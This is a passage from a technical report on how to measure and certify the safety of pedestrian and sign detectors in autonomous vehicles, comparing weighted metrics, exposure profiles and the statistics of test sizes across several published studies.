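| Condition | Misses per 100,000 encounters | Share of encounters in town | Failures per 100,000 hours in town | Share of encounters in valley | Failures per 100,000 hours in valley |
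|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.4 | 85% | 0.68 | 60% | 0.48 |
| Low sun | 4.0 | 10% | 0.80 | 20% | 1.60 |
| Fog | 5.2 | 5% | 0.52 | 20% | 2.08 |
| All misses | | 100% | 2.00 | 100% | 4.16 |

The last two columns are for a town of the same size in a river valley, where fog and low sun are more common. Adding 1.0 for false alarms gives 3.0 failures per 100,000 hours in the first town and 5.16 in the valley. The ratio drops from 1.67 to 0.97, so the same model that passes in the first town fails in the valley.

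*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows how strong such effects can be for real detectors. The team simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 48 km/h and ran five detectors, all trained on the same public dataset, on the camera images. They averaged the detectors' confidence scores, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign, its stopping distance, and then stay above 0.75.

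The first set of experiments combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, giving 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. The second set added 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and more obstructions, including altered signs. Results were good in many scenarios of the first set. Of the weather factors, fog and sun height worsened results the most, and results were worse when several problems occurred together.

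| Scenario | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence finally reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Parked ambulance hides part of the sign, clear daylight | About 0 | 13.5 m |
| Same ambulance, heavy rain at night | About 0 | 12.5 m |
| Sign with altered colours and texture, clear daylight | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Similar altered sign, dense fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

The ambulance result is the most worrying for an ordinary route because it involves no bad weather or vandalism. The team also made two recordings with a real car while a person stood partly in front of the sign. At 40 km/h, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was within its stopping distance of about 19 m. Agreement between detectors therefore doesn't prove that they are right, as the tests of redundant detectors suggested. At 16 km/h, the average confidence rose above 0.75 in good time but then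 fell from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 m from the sign. A test that recorded only the first detection would have missed this drop.

The study's results are hard to use in a score, partly because the team used the dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 m in every simulation, including those with heavy rain. Their formula gives about 51 m on wet asphalt, so a detector that recognised the sign at 30 m in the rain would pass even though the car could not stop in time.

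The result for the height of the sun compares darkness with daylight, because the lowest setting in the first set puts the sun 10 degrees below the horizon and the next puts it 23 degrees above. It therefore gives little information about the effect of a low sun shining into the camera at the end of a street.

The pass mark applies to the average confidence of the five detectors, not to any single detector. If four of them gave a confidence of 0.9 and the fifth found nothing, the average would be 0.72 and the scenario would fail, even though a car using any one of the four might have stopped.

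Above all, the study has no exposure weights. In the first set, dense fog occurs in a third of the scenarios, darkness in another third (with some overlap), and an obstruction in three quarters. Few real routes have these conditions so often, so the share of failed scenarios would not be a failure probability. Vassilev and colleagues wanted to find out which conditions matter, and an even grid suits that purpose. They regard testing every combination as a fundamental limitation because the number of scenarios grows so quickly, and they suggest random sampling instead. One more factor with three levels would increase the number of scenarios from 972 to 2,916. If testers drew conditions as often as they occur on the route, the sample would also provide the missing weights, though it would contain few cases of rare combinations.

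### Risk indicators for separate scenarios

Researchers at the testing company Neurocat and at Volkswagen had already proposed weights for such scenarios. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, calculate a separate key risk indicator for each scenario, such as rain in a city. The indicator is the average damage that the model's outputs would cause, according to a loss function that the user defines. The total risk is then

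total risk = α₁ × risk₁ + α₂ × risk₂ + … + αₙ × riskₙ

The weights α add up to 1 and can represent how likely each scenario is. The method saves the model's result for every test image and disturbance. If the operator moves from the town to the valley, the assessor can change the weights and recompute the sum from the stored results without rerunning the model. Developers can also use the separate indicators to see which conditions cause the risk.

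The case study does not use the weights. Schwerdtner and colleagues tested 20 networks on small pictures from a research dataset with four groups of disturbances (sensor faults, random noise, weather and deliberate attacks). They measured how often a disturbance changed the network's answer, and took a plain average of all indicators as the final risk. Attacks therefore make up about a quarter of the total. In the paper's example of a city, the chance of an attack on a street sign is 0.1 per cent, so a plain average would give attacks roughly 250 times too much weight there. This could change which network looks safest, because one of the training methods made networks more resistant to attacks but hardly affected their response to other disturbances.

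An assessor also cannot compare the total directly with an hourly limit, because it is an average damage per image.

### The exposure-weighted sum in *Bounding the Black Box*

A more recent proposal, *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), does include an hourly limit. It divides certification into two stages. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability δ and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. Then a statistical test calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if the bound is no higher than δ. The test needs no access to the network's internals, so an independent laboratory could repeat it.

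This separation stops a developer from choosing the limit after seeing the result. Levy and Perl compare δ with a speed limit, which also allows some accidents in return for mobility, and argue that engineers cannot settle this kind of trade-off on their own.

One example is a camera system for automatic emergency braking that is subject to three disturbances. The weighted sum of the failure probabilities must stay within δ.

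ω₁ × P(failure | glare) + ω₂ × P(failure | scratched lens) + ω₃ × P(failure | sensor noise) ≤ δ

Each weight ω is an estimate of how often its condition occurs. Sensor noise is always present, so its weight is 1. Glare gets a high weight and scratches a low one, but the paper gives no numerical values for either. The authority can then set a separate permissible failure probability for each condition, and a rare condition can have a higher one. For example, with weights of 0.1 for glare, 0.01 for scratches and 1 for noise, and a δ of one in a billion, the permissible failure probabilities could be 3, 30 and 0.4 in a billion. Their weighted sum is then exactly δ.

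The test estimates each probability from images in which the network has correctly found a pedestrian. It makes many randomly disturbed copies of each image and records the highest confidence that the network gives to a wrong answer on each copy. If these values follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the test uses that distribution to calculate how often the network would give a wrong answer. It then averages the results over all images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

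The sum has the right structure for a score, but the units do not match. Levy and Perl set δ at one in a billion per hour, while the test measures a probability per disturbed image. In the shuttle example, 20 encounters an hour with 50 images each produce 1,000 images of pedestrians an hour. A network that errs on one such image in a billion would err once in a million hours, which is 1,000 times the stated rate. Most of those errors would be harmless, so the true failure frequency could be far lower. The proposal has no step that converts the error probability per image into a failure frequency per hour.

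The test also starts only from images that the network has classified correctly. In the shuttle's first test, the detector missed 10 of the 100 pedestrians. The procedure would discard those 10 images and examine how robust the detector is on the other 90, so a detector could get a very good result while missing one pedestrian in ten under normal conditions. Pai's suggestion would account for these misses, because errors due to fragility and all other errors would together have to stay within one tolerable failure probability.

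A limit of one in a billion is also far beyond the accuracy the method has demonstrated. In one check on a language model, it estimated a robustness of 94.44 per cent, while an exhaustive count gave 94.61 per cent. This is good agreement for most purposes, but the difference of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the limit. Levy and Perl point out that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the necessary number of samples in advance, but they do not give the number. For a limit of one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence, a developer would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if none of them produced a failure.

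Levy and Perl acknowledge several other limits. If the confidence values do not follow a normal distribution, the method cannot issue a valid certificate. Random sampling may miss a narrow range of disturbances in which the network fails badly. If the authority describes the operating conditions incorrectly, the certificate will not apply to the actual ones. The paper presents the braking system as a proof of concept and reports no measured failure rates for it, so nobody yet knows whether a real detector could pass.

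Treating the disturbances separately also overlooks their combined effect when they occur together. If glare affects 10 per cent of encounters and a scratched lens independently affects 5 per cent, both are present in 0.5 per cent. Suppose the detector performs well under either disturbance alone but misses one pedestrian in 1,000 when light scatters on the scratches. This adds 0.5 misses per 100,000 encounters, half as many as Model A has in total, and no term in the sum includes them. The NIST experiments suggest that such combinations deserve attention. An assessor can account for them by defining conditions that do not overlap, such as glare on a clean lens, glare on a scratched lens, and a scratched lens without glare. The shares then add up to 100 per cent of encounters, and each condition needs its own miss rate.

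## Weighting errors by how dangerous they are

The failure-frequency formula uses an average chance that a miss becomes a failure, which was one in ten in the town example. Individual misses can be much more or less dangerous. If the detector misses a pedestrian ten metres ahead, the shuttle could hit that person within two seconds, whereas missing a parked car behind the shuttle has no effect. Recall drops by the same amount in both cases because each miss adds one false negative.

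Several research teams have proposed measures that give dangerous errors more weight. Ideally, an error's weight would be proportional to the chance that it causes a failure. The published weights are stand-ins for that chance, calculated from distances, speeds or likely injuries.

### Ordinary and weighted recall in one scene

Ceccarelli and Montecchi give each object a criticality weight κ between 0 and 1. The weight combines three values, one each for the object's current distance from the vehicle (κ_d), how close the object will pass if both keep their speed and direction (κ_r), and the time until that closest point (κ_t). All three values follow the same curve.

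value = max(0, 1 − x² / Z²)

Here x is the distance or time, and Z is a limit beyond which the value is zero. The user sets the three limits. If the object and the vehicle are moving apart, κ_r and κ_t are zero. The weight is then

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d) × (1 − κ_r) × (1 − κ_t)

Suppose the shuttle is driving straight ahead at 20 km/h with four objects around it. The limits, taken from one of Ceccarelli and Montecchi's illustrations, are 30 m for present distance, 20 m for passing distance and 8 seconds for time.

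| Object | κ_d | κ_r | κ_t | Weight κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian standing in the lane, 10 m ahead | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Car parked at the roadside, 20 m ahead and 3 m to the side | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Car parked 25 m behind | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Car 28 m ahead, pulling away | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

Safety-weighted recall is the total weight of the detected objects divided by the total weight of all objects, which is 2.44 here. A detector that misses one of the four objects has an ordinary recall of 3/4, or 0.75, whichever object it misses. Its weighted recall is 1.44 / 2.44 = 0.59 if it misses the pedestrian and 2.13 / 2.44 = 0.87 if it misses the car behind.

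Reliability-weighted precision weights false alarms the same way, because a false alarm close to the vehicle is more likely to interrupt the drive. Suppose the detector that missed the car behind also reports a pedestrian who isn't there. If the false pedestrian is in the lane just ahead, with a weight of 1, weighted precision is 2.13 / 3.13 = 0.68. If it is far away, with a weight of 0.13, weighted precision is 2.13 / 2.26 = 0.94. Ordinary precision is 0.75 in both cases.

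The weighting also has weaknesses. In this scene, the car at the roadside has practically the same weight as the pedestrian, so a detector that misses only the car also gets 0.59, although the shuttle would drive past the car without touching it. The weight is close to 1 whenever any of the three values is, and it does not depend on whether the object is a person or a car.

A wrong speed estimate can even raise weighted recall enough to hide a miss, because the full definition weights detected objects in the numerator by the detector's own estimates of their position and speed. If the detector misses the pedestrian and also reports the departing car as stationary, the car's estimated weight rises from 0.13 to 1, and weighted recall rises from 0.59 to 2.31 / 2.44 = 0.95.

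The result also depends on the limits. The next table changes only the limit for present distance.

| Distance limit | Weighted recall, pedestrian missed | Weighted recall, car behind missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 30 m | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 50 m | 0.71 | 0.78 |

With a pass mark of 0.7, the detector that misses the pedestrian would fail at the two shorter limits and pass at 50 m.

### Scores that include likely injuries

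A car that hits a cyclist will usually do more harm than one that hits another car at the same speed. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, which Volk and colleagues first presented in 2020, accounts for this. The detection part of their score, S_D, starts from two standard measures.

S_D = (MODA + MODP) / 2

MODA is 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses plus false alarms) to real objects. MODP is the average IoU of the matched boxes, and the method reduces it further for badly placed boxes close to the vehicle. The tracking part has a similar structure.

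Two factors then lower the score. The first penalises late detection. Delays of up to 0.1 seconds have no effect, but a delay as long as the vehicle's braking time reduces the score to zero. The second depends on the worst collision that a missed object could cause. The method predicts where everything will be over slightly more than the braking time and checks whether a missed object comes too close. The factor is 0.9 if the collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 if minor injuries are likely, 0.5 if serious injuries are likely and 0 if death is likely.

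Volk and colleagues increased the speeds in a recorded scene from KITTI to create a collision course. A detector found five of the nine objects and raised no false alarms, so recall was 56 per cent and precision 100 per cent. The score was 0 because one of the missed objects was a cyclist whom the car could have killed.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), from the same group at the University of Tübingen, later developed a successor in *EPSM*. It scores object and lane detection together, because an error in one can make an error in the other more dangerous. If a car misjudges its lane and also misses an object in the lane it thinks it is in, it may drive straight into that object.

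The object part of the score combines criticality c with the severity of the possible injury. For other vehicles, c depends mainly on the time to collision or closest approach. ISO 26262 combines exposure and severity in a similar way.

S_obj = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

The weight w of a missed object is criticality times severity. Detected objects must have zero weight, since a perfect detector would otherwise lose points. The most dangerous miss counts 16 times and the next most dangerous counts 4 times, so that many harmless detections cannot make up for one dangerous miss.

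A second formula combines the object score with a lane score, which depends on how far ahead and how accurately the system detects the lane.

S = 1 − (((1 − S_obj)⁵ + (1 − S_lane)⁵) / 2)^(1/5)

The fifth power gives the worse score more influence. An object score of 0.9 and a lane score of 0.3 combine to give 0.39, below their average of 0.60. A final adjustment lowers the score if a missed object lies in a wrongly detected lane, and raises it slightly if correct lane detection would keep the car away from the missed object.

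Both teams argue for a single score because it makes systems easy to compare. Volk and colleagues object that the standard measures produce four separate results, which take longer to evaluate and don't account for how relevant each object is. They want one value in a fixed range that engineers can compare across road scenes and weather conditions. Ceccarelli and Montecchi add that a measure of safety alone would favour a detector that raises many false alarms, so they combine both kinds of error in one figure. These are good reasons during development, when an engineer may have dozens of versions to compare. Both Tübingen teams say that their scores can't guarantee a vehicle's safety.

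### What the class names mean

EPSM keeps the five verbal classes of the 2020 score but renames most of them.

| Score | Stated meaning | Name in the 2020 score | Name in EPSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | High risk of fatality | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| 0.2–0.4 | Risk of "serious violation" | Bad | Very bad |
| 0.4–0.6 | Low probability of minor injuries | Good | Bad |
| 0.6–0.8 | Low risk of material damage | Very good | Good |
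| 0.8–1.0 | High probability of safe status | Excellent | Very good |

("Violation" is presumably a mistranslation of the German word *Verletzung*, which can also mean injury.)

A score of 0.5 is therefore good in one scheme and bad in the other, although its stated meaning is the same in both. Gamerdinger and colleagues also calculate the older score for their own test data and describe its average of 0.51 as representing severe accidents, but in both schemes that value is supposed to mean a low probability of minor injuries.

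None of these classes corresponds to a measured accident rate. Volk and colleagues set the factors for minor and serious injuries by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into steps, and avoided stricter values because the score would drop too fast. As a result, the classes can contradict the factors. Suppose a detector finds nine of ten objects and places the boxes well, so S_D is 0.9, but the tenth object could cause a collision with serious injuries. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.45, which falls in the class "good, low probability of minor injuries".

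EPSM has a better starting point because it takes injury risks from statistical models of real accidents. For a pedestrian aged A hit at V km/h, the probability of death or serious injury is

P = e^z / (1 + e^z), where z = −2.9893 + 0.0013V² + 0.0286A

If the shuttle hits an 80-year-old at 20 km/h, this probability is 45 per cent. But EPSM treats any probability below 50 per cent as no injury, and converts 45 per cent to a severity of about 0.36. If this pedestrian is the only object in the scene and the detector misses her, the object score is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, which is classed as "good, low risk of bodywork damage". The 45 per cent probability would be more informative to an assessor than this score or its class.

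### Measuring errors by the braking they require

Physical units avoid the need for invented class names. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard a vehicle would have to brake or steer because of each error. For a stationary object in the vehicle's path, the required braking is

braking = v² / (2 × (distance − v × reaction time))

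where v is the vehicle's speed. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the shuttle would have to brake at 1.9 m/s² for a pedestrian 10 m ahead, which is comfortable. If the detector doesn't find the pedestrian until 4 m, the shuttle needs 6.6 m/s², which is emergency braking. The measure for a miss is the highest braking needed at any point while the object remains undetected. A parked car behind the shuttle requires none, so it scores zero.

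The measure for a false alarm is the speed the vehicle would lose, calculated as the average deceleration multiplied by how long the false alarm lasts. A false pedestrian detection that makes the shuttle brake at 1.9 m/s² for two seconds slows it by 3.8 m/s, or about 14 km/h.

A third measure gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object.

sideways acceleration = 2 × sideways distance / time²

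The shuttle has 1.5 seconds left after the reaction time to avoid the pedestrian 10 m ahead. If it needs to move 1.75 m to the side, the required lateral acceleration is 1.6 m/s².

| Measure | Safe | Moderate | Critical | Imminent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking needed after a miss (m/s²) | Below 2 | 2–4 | 4–6 | Above 6 |
| Speed lost to a false alarm (m/s) | Below 1 | 1–2.5 | 2.5–5 | Above 5 |
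| Sideways acceleration (m/s²) | Below 1 | 1–2 | 2–4 | Above 4 |

Kaul and colleagues report braking and steering separately because a combined figure might not show which manoeuvre would help. In one recording, a detector missed the car ahead for 38 images. Braking alone would have required the maximum of 10 m/s², but a gentle lane change at 0.5 m/s² would have been enough if the next lane was free.

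The numbers can be unrealistic even though they are in physical units. The largest speed loss from a single false alarm was 200 m/s, or 720 km/h. That equals 20 seconds of emergency braking, and any car would have stopped long before then.

A bigger problem is that the filter that decides which objects could collide with the car has no information about lanes. It assumes that vehicles may accelerate or swerve within certain limits. On nuScenes, about 90 per cent of the missed cars in the critical or imminent class were not in the test car's path, and the median distance to the side was more than 20 m. A stricter filter, which assumes that vehicles continue moving as they are, reduced the number of critical or imminent misses from 2,946 to 47. The lower count is not a reliable measure of dangerous misses either, because the stricter filter can overlook a car that is about to turn. Kaul and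 colleagues conclude that their scores are suitable for finding errors worth investigating but not for safety certification.

### Whether weighting changes the ranking

A weighted measure is of little use for choosing a detector if it always ranks detectors the same way as an ordinary one. Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine detectors by average precision, which summarises precision and recall over many confidence thresholds, and by a weighted version of it. They used the 150 validation recordings of nuScenes and counted only cars. When a detection had to be within 0.5 m of the true position, the two rankings differed for 567 of the 1,500 combinations of the three limits they tried. With a matching distance of 4 m, they differed for 1,425.

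The scores differ less than the changes in ranking suggest. At 4 m, the detector with the best average precision had 0.889 and the next had 0.886. With one of the settings that changed the ranking most, their weighted scores were 0.926 and 0.929. Such small differences could be due to the choice of recordings, and the paper gives no margin of error. Two camera-only detectors had by far the lowest average precision at 0.5 m and stayed in the last two places with every setting.

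Volk and colleagues found larger changes with three detectors on KITTI and three simulated scenes. They compared their score with mean average precision, the average over all object classes.

| Scene | Mean average precision | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | RRC 0.69, Faster-RCNN 0.64, YOLOv3 0.51 | RRC 0.69, YOLOv3 0.48, Faster-RCNN 0.46 |
| Motorway | YOLOv3 0.21, Faster-RCNN 0.09, RRC 0.04 | RRC 0.19, YOLOv3 0.14, Faster-RCNN 0.11 |
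| Junction | YOLOv3 0.35, Faster-RCNN 0.12, RRC 0.09 | YOLOv3 0.20, RRC 0.16, Faster-RCNN 0.14 |
| Country road | YOLOv3 0.60, Faster-RCNN 0.30, RRC 0.14 | RRC 0.79, YOLOv3 0.78, Faster-RCNN 0.52 |

The detectors' ranking changes in every scene, and RRC goes from last to first in two of them. But the country road contains only two objects, one too far away to matter. RRC had a recall of 0.14 there, so by the published formula its score could not exceed (0.14 + 1) / 2 = 0.57. The reported 0.79 is possible only if the calculation leaves out the distant object or averages differently. On the motorway, all three detectors are in the class "insufficient", so the new ranking has little practical value.

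Kaul and colleagues tested three combinations of detector and tracking software on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another driving dataset. These are their results for cars on nuScenes, where an error that lasts for several images counts once.

| System | Misses | Total braking needed (m/s²) | False alarms | Total speed lost (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 7,550 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 8,247 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
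| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 9,766 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

AB3DMOT has fewer false alarms than CenterPoint, but they last longer and cause 50 per cent more lost speed, so ranking by effort reverses the order given by counting errors. The study has eight comparisons, covering cars and trucks, two datasets and two kinds of error, and in the other seven both methods give the same order. BEVFusion has the fewest false alarms and the most misses, so a single score could put it first or last depending on how much lost speed, in metres per second, is treated as equal to one missed car.

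Gamerdinger and colleagues used simulated sensors in 159 scenarios that each end in a collision between two vehicles. They did not rank any detectors. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.97 for objects, while the average EPSM score was 0.55. In one scenario, the sensor missed a car approaching from the left. EPSM's object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the car came closer, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The experiment shows that EPSM responds to a dangerous miss as intended, but it cannot show whether low scores predict collisions because every scenario ends in one.

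### A comparison with a route planner

A weighted measure should get worse when an error would make the vehicle drive differently. In *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) checked the criticality weights against planning KL-divergence (PKL), which compares the vehicle's likely path as a planning program works it out from the true objects and from the detected ones. PKL is zero if the two results are the same and rises as they diverge.

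The team ran one detector on random moments from nuScenes, again counting only cars. They made two more sets by adding up to three false cars near the vehicle in one and removing up to three correct detections in the other. After exclusions, the three sets each contained between 739 and 923 moments. For each moment, the team combined weighted precision and weighted recall into one figure and compared it with PKL. The table shows the rank correlation, which is 1 if the moments fall in the same order on both measures and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

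| Set | All moments | Moments with at most four cars |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's own output | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Detections removed | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| False cars added | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Both measures got worse on average as the team added more errors, but they often gave conflicting results for individual moments. In one scene, the test car turns right at a junction while two cars cross in front of it. One detector reported two false cars just ahead. It scored well below the other detector under the criticality weights (0.69 against 0.96) but far better on PKL (0.68 against 3.67, where lower is better). The other detector's PKL improved to 3.31 when the team removed its correct detection of the nearest car.

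Rønnestad and colleagues conclude that the two measures indicate safety from different perspectives and should be used together. The correlations support a weaker conclusion, because PKL depends on how well the planner drives. Agreement with PKL would not prove that a measure reflects danger, and disagreement does not show which of the two is wrong. Two of the three researchers also devised the criticality weights. The team did not compare either measure with collisions and left a comparison with human judgement to future work.

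### Choosing the weights

So far, researchers have chosen the weights themselves or left them to whoever uses the measure. Ceccarelli and Montecchi say the limits should follow from the requirements of the application, and stress that their weights are not probabilities. Researchers can reasonably work this way, but a certifier has to fix both the limits and the confidence threshold before the test.

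Weights for pedestrians are especially unsettled because people on foot can change direction at any moment. EPSM gives a pedestrian full criticality within a circle whose radius is four times the pedestrian's speed. The radius is 5 to 6 m at walking pace and zero for someone standing still in the lane. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a new measure that focuses on the uncertainty of pedestrians' movements, along with a labelled dataset.

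A certifier could instead derive the weights from crash simulations with inserted misses, as Salay and colleagues suggest. Suppose the shuttle crashes in 60 per cent of runs where it does not detect a pedestrian until 5 m away, and in 1 per cent of runs where it does not detect one until 20 m away. The weights would then be 0.6 and 0.01. If the detector makes 2 misses of the first kind and 50 of the second in 100,000 hours, the weighted total is 2 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.01 = 1.7 crashes per 100,000 hours, which the certifier can compare with a tolerable failure rate.

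## How much test data the score needs

The total of 1.7 crashes per 100,000 hours is based on only two misses at 5 m. If a detector averages two such misses in 100,000 hours, about one in seven tests of that length will record none, and about one in 20 will record five or more. The other inputs to a score are estimates too. A certifier should therefore compare the limit with an upper confidence bound rather than the measured rate. The bound is a value that the true rate is unlikely to exceed, given the data.

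In Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, a network that recognises roadworks signs finds 470 of 480 signs, a recall of 98 per cent. The range that contains the true recall with 95 per cent probability starts at 96 per cent, so the network could be missing 4 per cent of signs instead of 2. The institute then lowers the figure to about 95 per cent to allow for how well the network's confidence scores match its accuracy. This adjustment is debatable, because once the tester has fixed a threshold, the calibration of the confidence scores doesn't change whether the network found a sign.

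### Tests without a miss

Suppose a detector misses a share p of all pedestrians. If a test has n independent encounters, the probability that the detector finds the pedestrian in all of them is (1 − p)^n. When a test produces no misses, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent.

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

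To support a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector must handle about 300,000 encounters without a miss. At 20 encounters an hour, that takes 15,000 hours, or five years for one shuttle that runs 3,000 hours a year. The pass mark in the town example was one miss in 400,000 encounters. Supporting that rate would take 1.2 million encounters without a miss, or 20 years for the same shuttle.

Hoeffding's inequality requires far more data than the 3/n rule because it does not account for how little variation very rare errors cause. For the limit of one in a billion in *Bounding the Black Box*, the 3/n rule, adjusted to 99 per cent confidence, requires 4.6 billion images without an error. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 500 million times as many. Under the 3/n rule, adjusted to 99.9 per cent confidence, a direct test of Pai's limit of 2 unconfirmed signs in 10,000 would take about 34,500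 approaches without a failure, not many more than the 26,393 separate images in his recall test.

Only independent encounters count toward n. Suppose each pedestrian appears ten times in the test, in the same coat at the same crossing, and the detector either always finds or always misses that person. The 300,000 encounters then include only 30,000 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 1 in 10,000.

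### Tests with some misses

A large test will usually record a few misses. If there are k misses in n encounters, the exact upper bound is the value of p that solves

sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

The left side is the probability of k or fewer misses. With k = 0, the equation reduces to the one for a test with no misses.

| Misses in the test | Upper bound | Encounters needed to support 1 in 100,000 | Hours at 20 encounters an hour |
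|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 300,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 474,000 | 23,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 630,000 | 31,500 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 775,000 | 38,800 |
| 10 | 17.0 / n | 1,700,000 | 84,800 |

A short test with no misses allowed will fail many good detectors. A detector whose true miss rate is half the limit has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300,000 encounters without a miss, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74 per cent chance. If the test has 775,000 encounters and allows three misses, these chances rise to 46 and 99 per cent.

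The applicant has to choose n and k before the test and report every attempt. A detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing a single attempt, but a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten. A manufacturer that retrains its model after each miss and restarts the test gets the same advantage if the certifier sees only the last test.

### Uncertainty in exposure and in the chance of failure

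The miss rate is one of five inputs to the failure frequency. Suppose the estimates for Model A in town come from the following evidence.

| Input | Evidence | Estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters per hour | 1,000 in a 50-hour survey | 20 | 21.1 |
| Misses per encounter | 3 in 300,000 | 0.00001 | 0.000026 |
| Chance that a miss becomes a failure | 10 of 100 simulated misses | 0.1 | 0.16 |
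| False alarms per hour | 150 in 15,000 hours | 0.01 | 0.0115 |
| Chance that a false alarm becomes a failure | 2 of 2,000 simulated false alarms | 0.001 | 0.0031 |

The estimates give 3 failures per 100,000 hours. The limit is 5, so the ratio of limit to failure frequency is 1.67 and the model passes. If every input is at its upper bound, the failure frequency is about 12.5 and the ratio is 0.40.

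This is too pessimistic, because all five inputs are unlikely to be so unfavourable at once. The assessor can instead draw each input at random from its range of plausible values, calculate the failure frequency, and repeat this thousands of times. For these data, 95 per cent of the results are below about 8 failures per 100,000 hours. Using that figure, the ratio is about 0.6, so Model A still does not pass.

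Most of the uncertainty comes from two small counts, the 3 misses and the 2 failures after simulated false alarms. Running ten times as many simulations would take little extra effort and, if 20 of them ended in failure, would cut the upper bound on the probability of failure after a false alarm from 0.0031 to 0.0015. A longer traffic survey would hardly change the result.

However, the bounds cover only chance variation. If the surveyors counted pedestrians during the school holidays, the true number of encounters could be far above 21.1 an hour. The simulated failures depend on assumptions about how quickly people step back, and more runs would not correct any errors in those assumptions.

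### The operational profile

An operational profile is the distribution of inputs that a system receives in use. For the shuttle, it includes how often pedestrians appear in fog or low sun, and how many of them are children. If the test data has a different mix, the measured miss rate will be wrong even if every label is correct.

In the earlier example, Model A missed 0.4 pedestrians per 100,000 in clear weather, 4.0 in low sun and 5.2 in fog. In the town, 85 per cent of encounters are in clear weather, 10 per cent in low sun and 5 per cent in fog, so the overall rate is 1.0 per 100,000. Suppose the manufacturer tests in summer, when the shares are 97, 2 and 1 per cent. The expected result is then 0.52, about half the true rate. A longer test in the same summer would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

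Weighting the miss rate in each condition by its share on the route corrects this, but only if the test has enough data for each condition. A summer test of 300,000 encounters contains only 3,000 in fog. Even with no misses in fog, the upper bound on the miss rate there is 1 in 1,000. With a weight of 5 per cent, fog alone adds 5 misses per 100,000 encounters to the overall bound, five times the rate the whole test was meant to support.

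NIST draws a similar distinction in its guidance for language models, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. It warns that the two can differ and need different calculations (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*).

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a reliability model for classifiers. The model estimates the probability that a network misclassifies an input drawn at random from the operational profile. It divides the inputs into regions small enough that every input in a region should have the same label, so testers can generate variations of an image without having someone label each one. The testers estimate the share of inputs the network gets wrong in each region. The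 model then adds up these shares, weighting each by the probability that an input from the profile falls in that region.

probability of misclassification = sum over all regions of (probability that an input falls in the region × share of the region misclassified)

Suppose there are only two regions. One contains 95 per cent of the inputs, and the network gets one in a million of them wrong. The other contains 5 per cent, and the network gets one in 10,000 wrong. The weighted sum is about 6 errors per million inputs, while a plain average of the two error rates would be about 50.

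Many robustness tests only check whether a region contains any error. Dong and colleagues consider the share of errors more useful, because hardly any network withstands every possible disturbance and every practical application accepts some risk. They tested the model on benchmark data, a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle. They also compared it with a common score, the average size of the smallest disturbance that changes a network's answer, and concluded that the two measure different things.

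The model needs an accurate operational profile, which the assessor has to estimate from recorded data. A condition absent from the recordings gets little or no weight. The result is also a probability per input, not per encounter.

Knowing the profile can reduce the amount of testing needed. Dong and colleagues describe earlier methods that select more informative test cases and still give unbiased results. For Model A, the most efficient mix would be about 63 per cent clear weather, 24 per cent low sun and 13 per cent fog. Once the results are weighted, this mix gives the same precision as the town's natural mix with about a quarter fewer encounters.

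### The argument that there are never enough images

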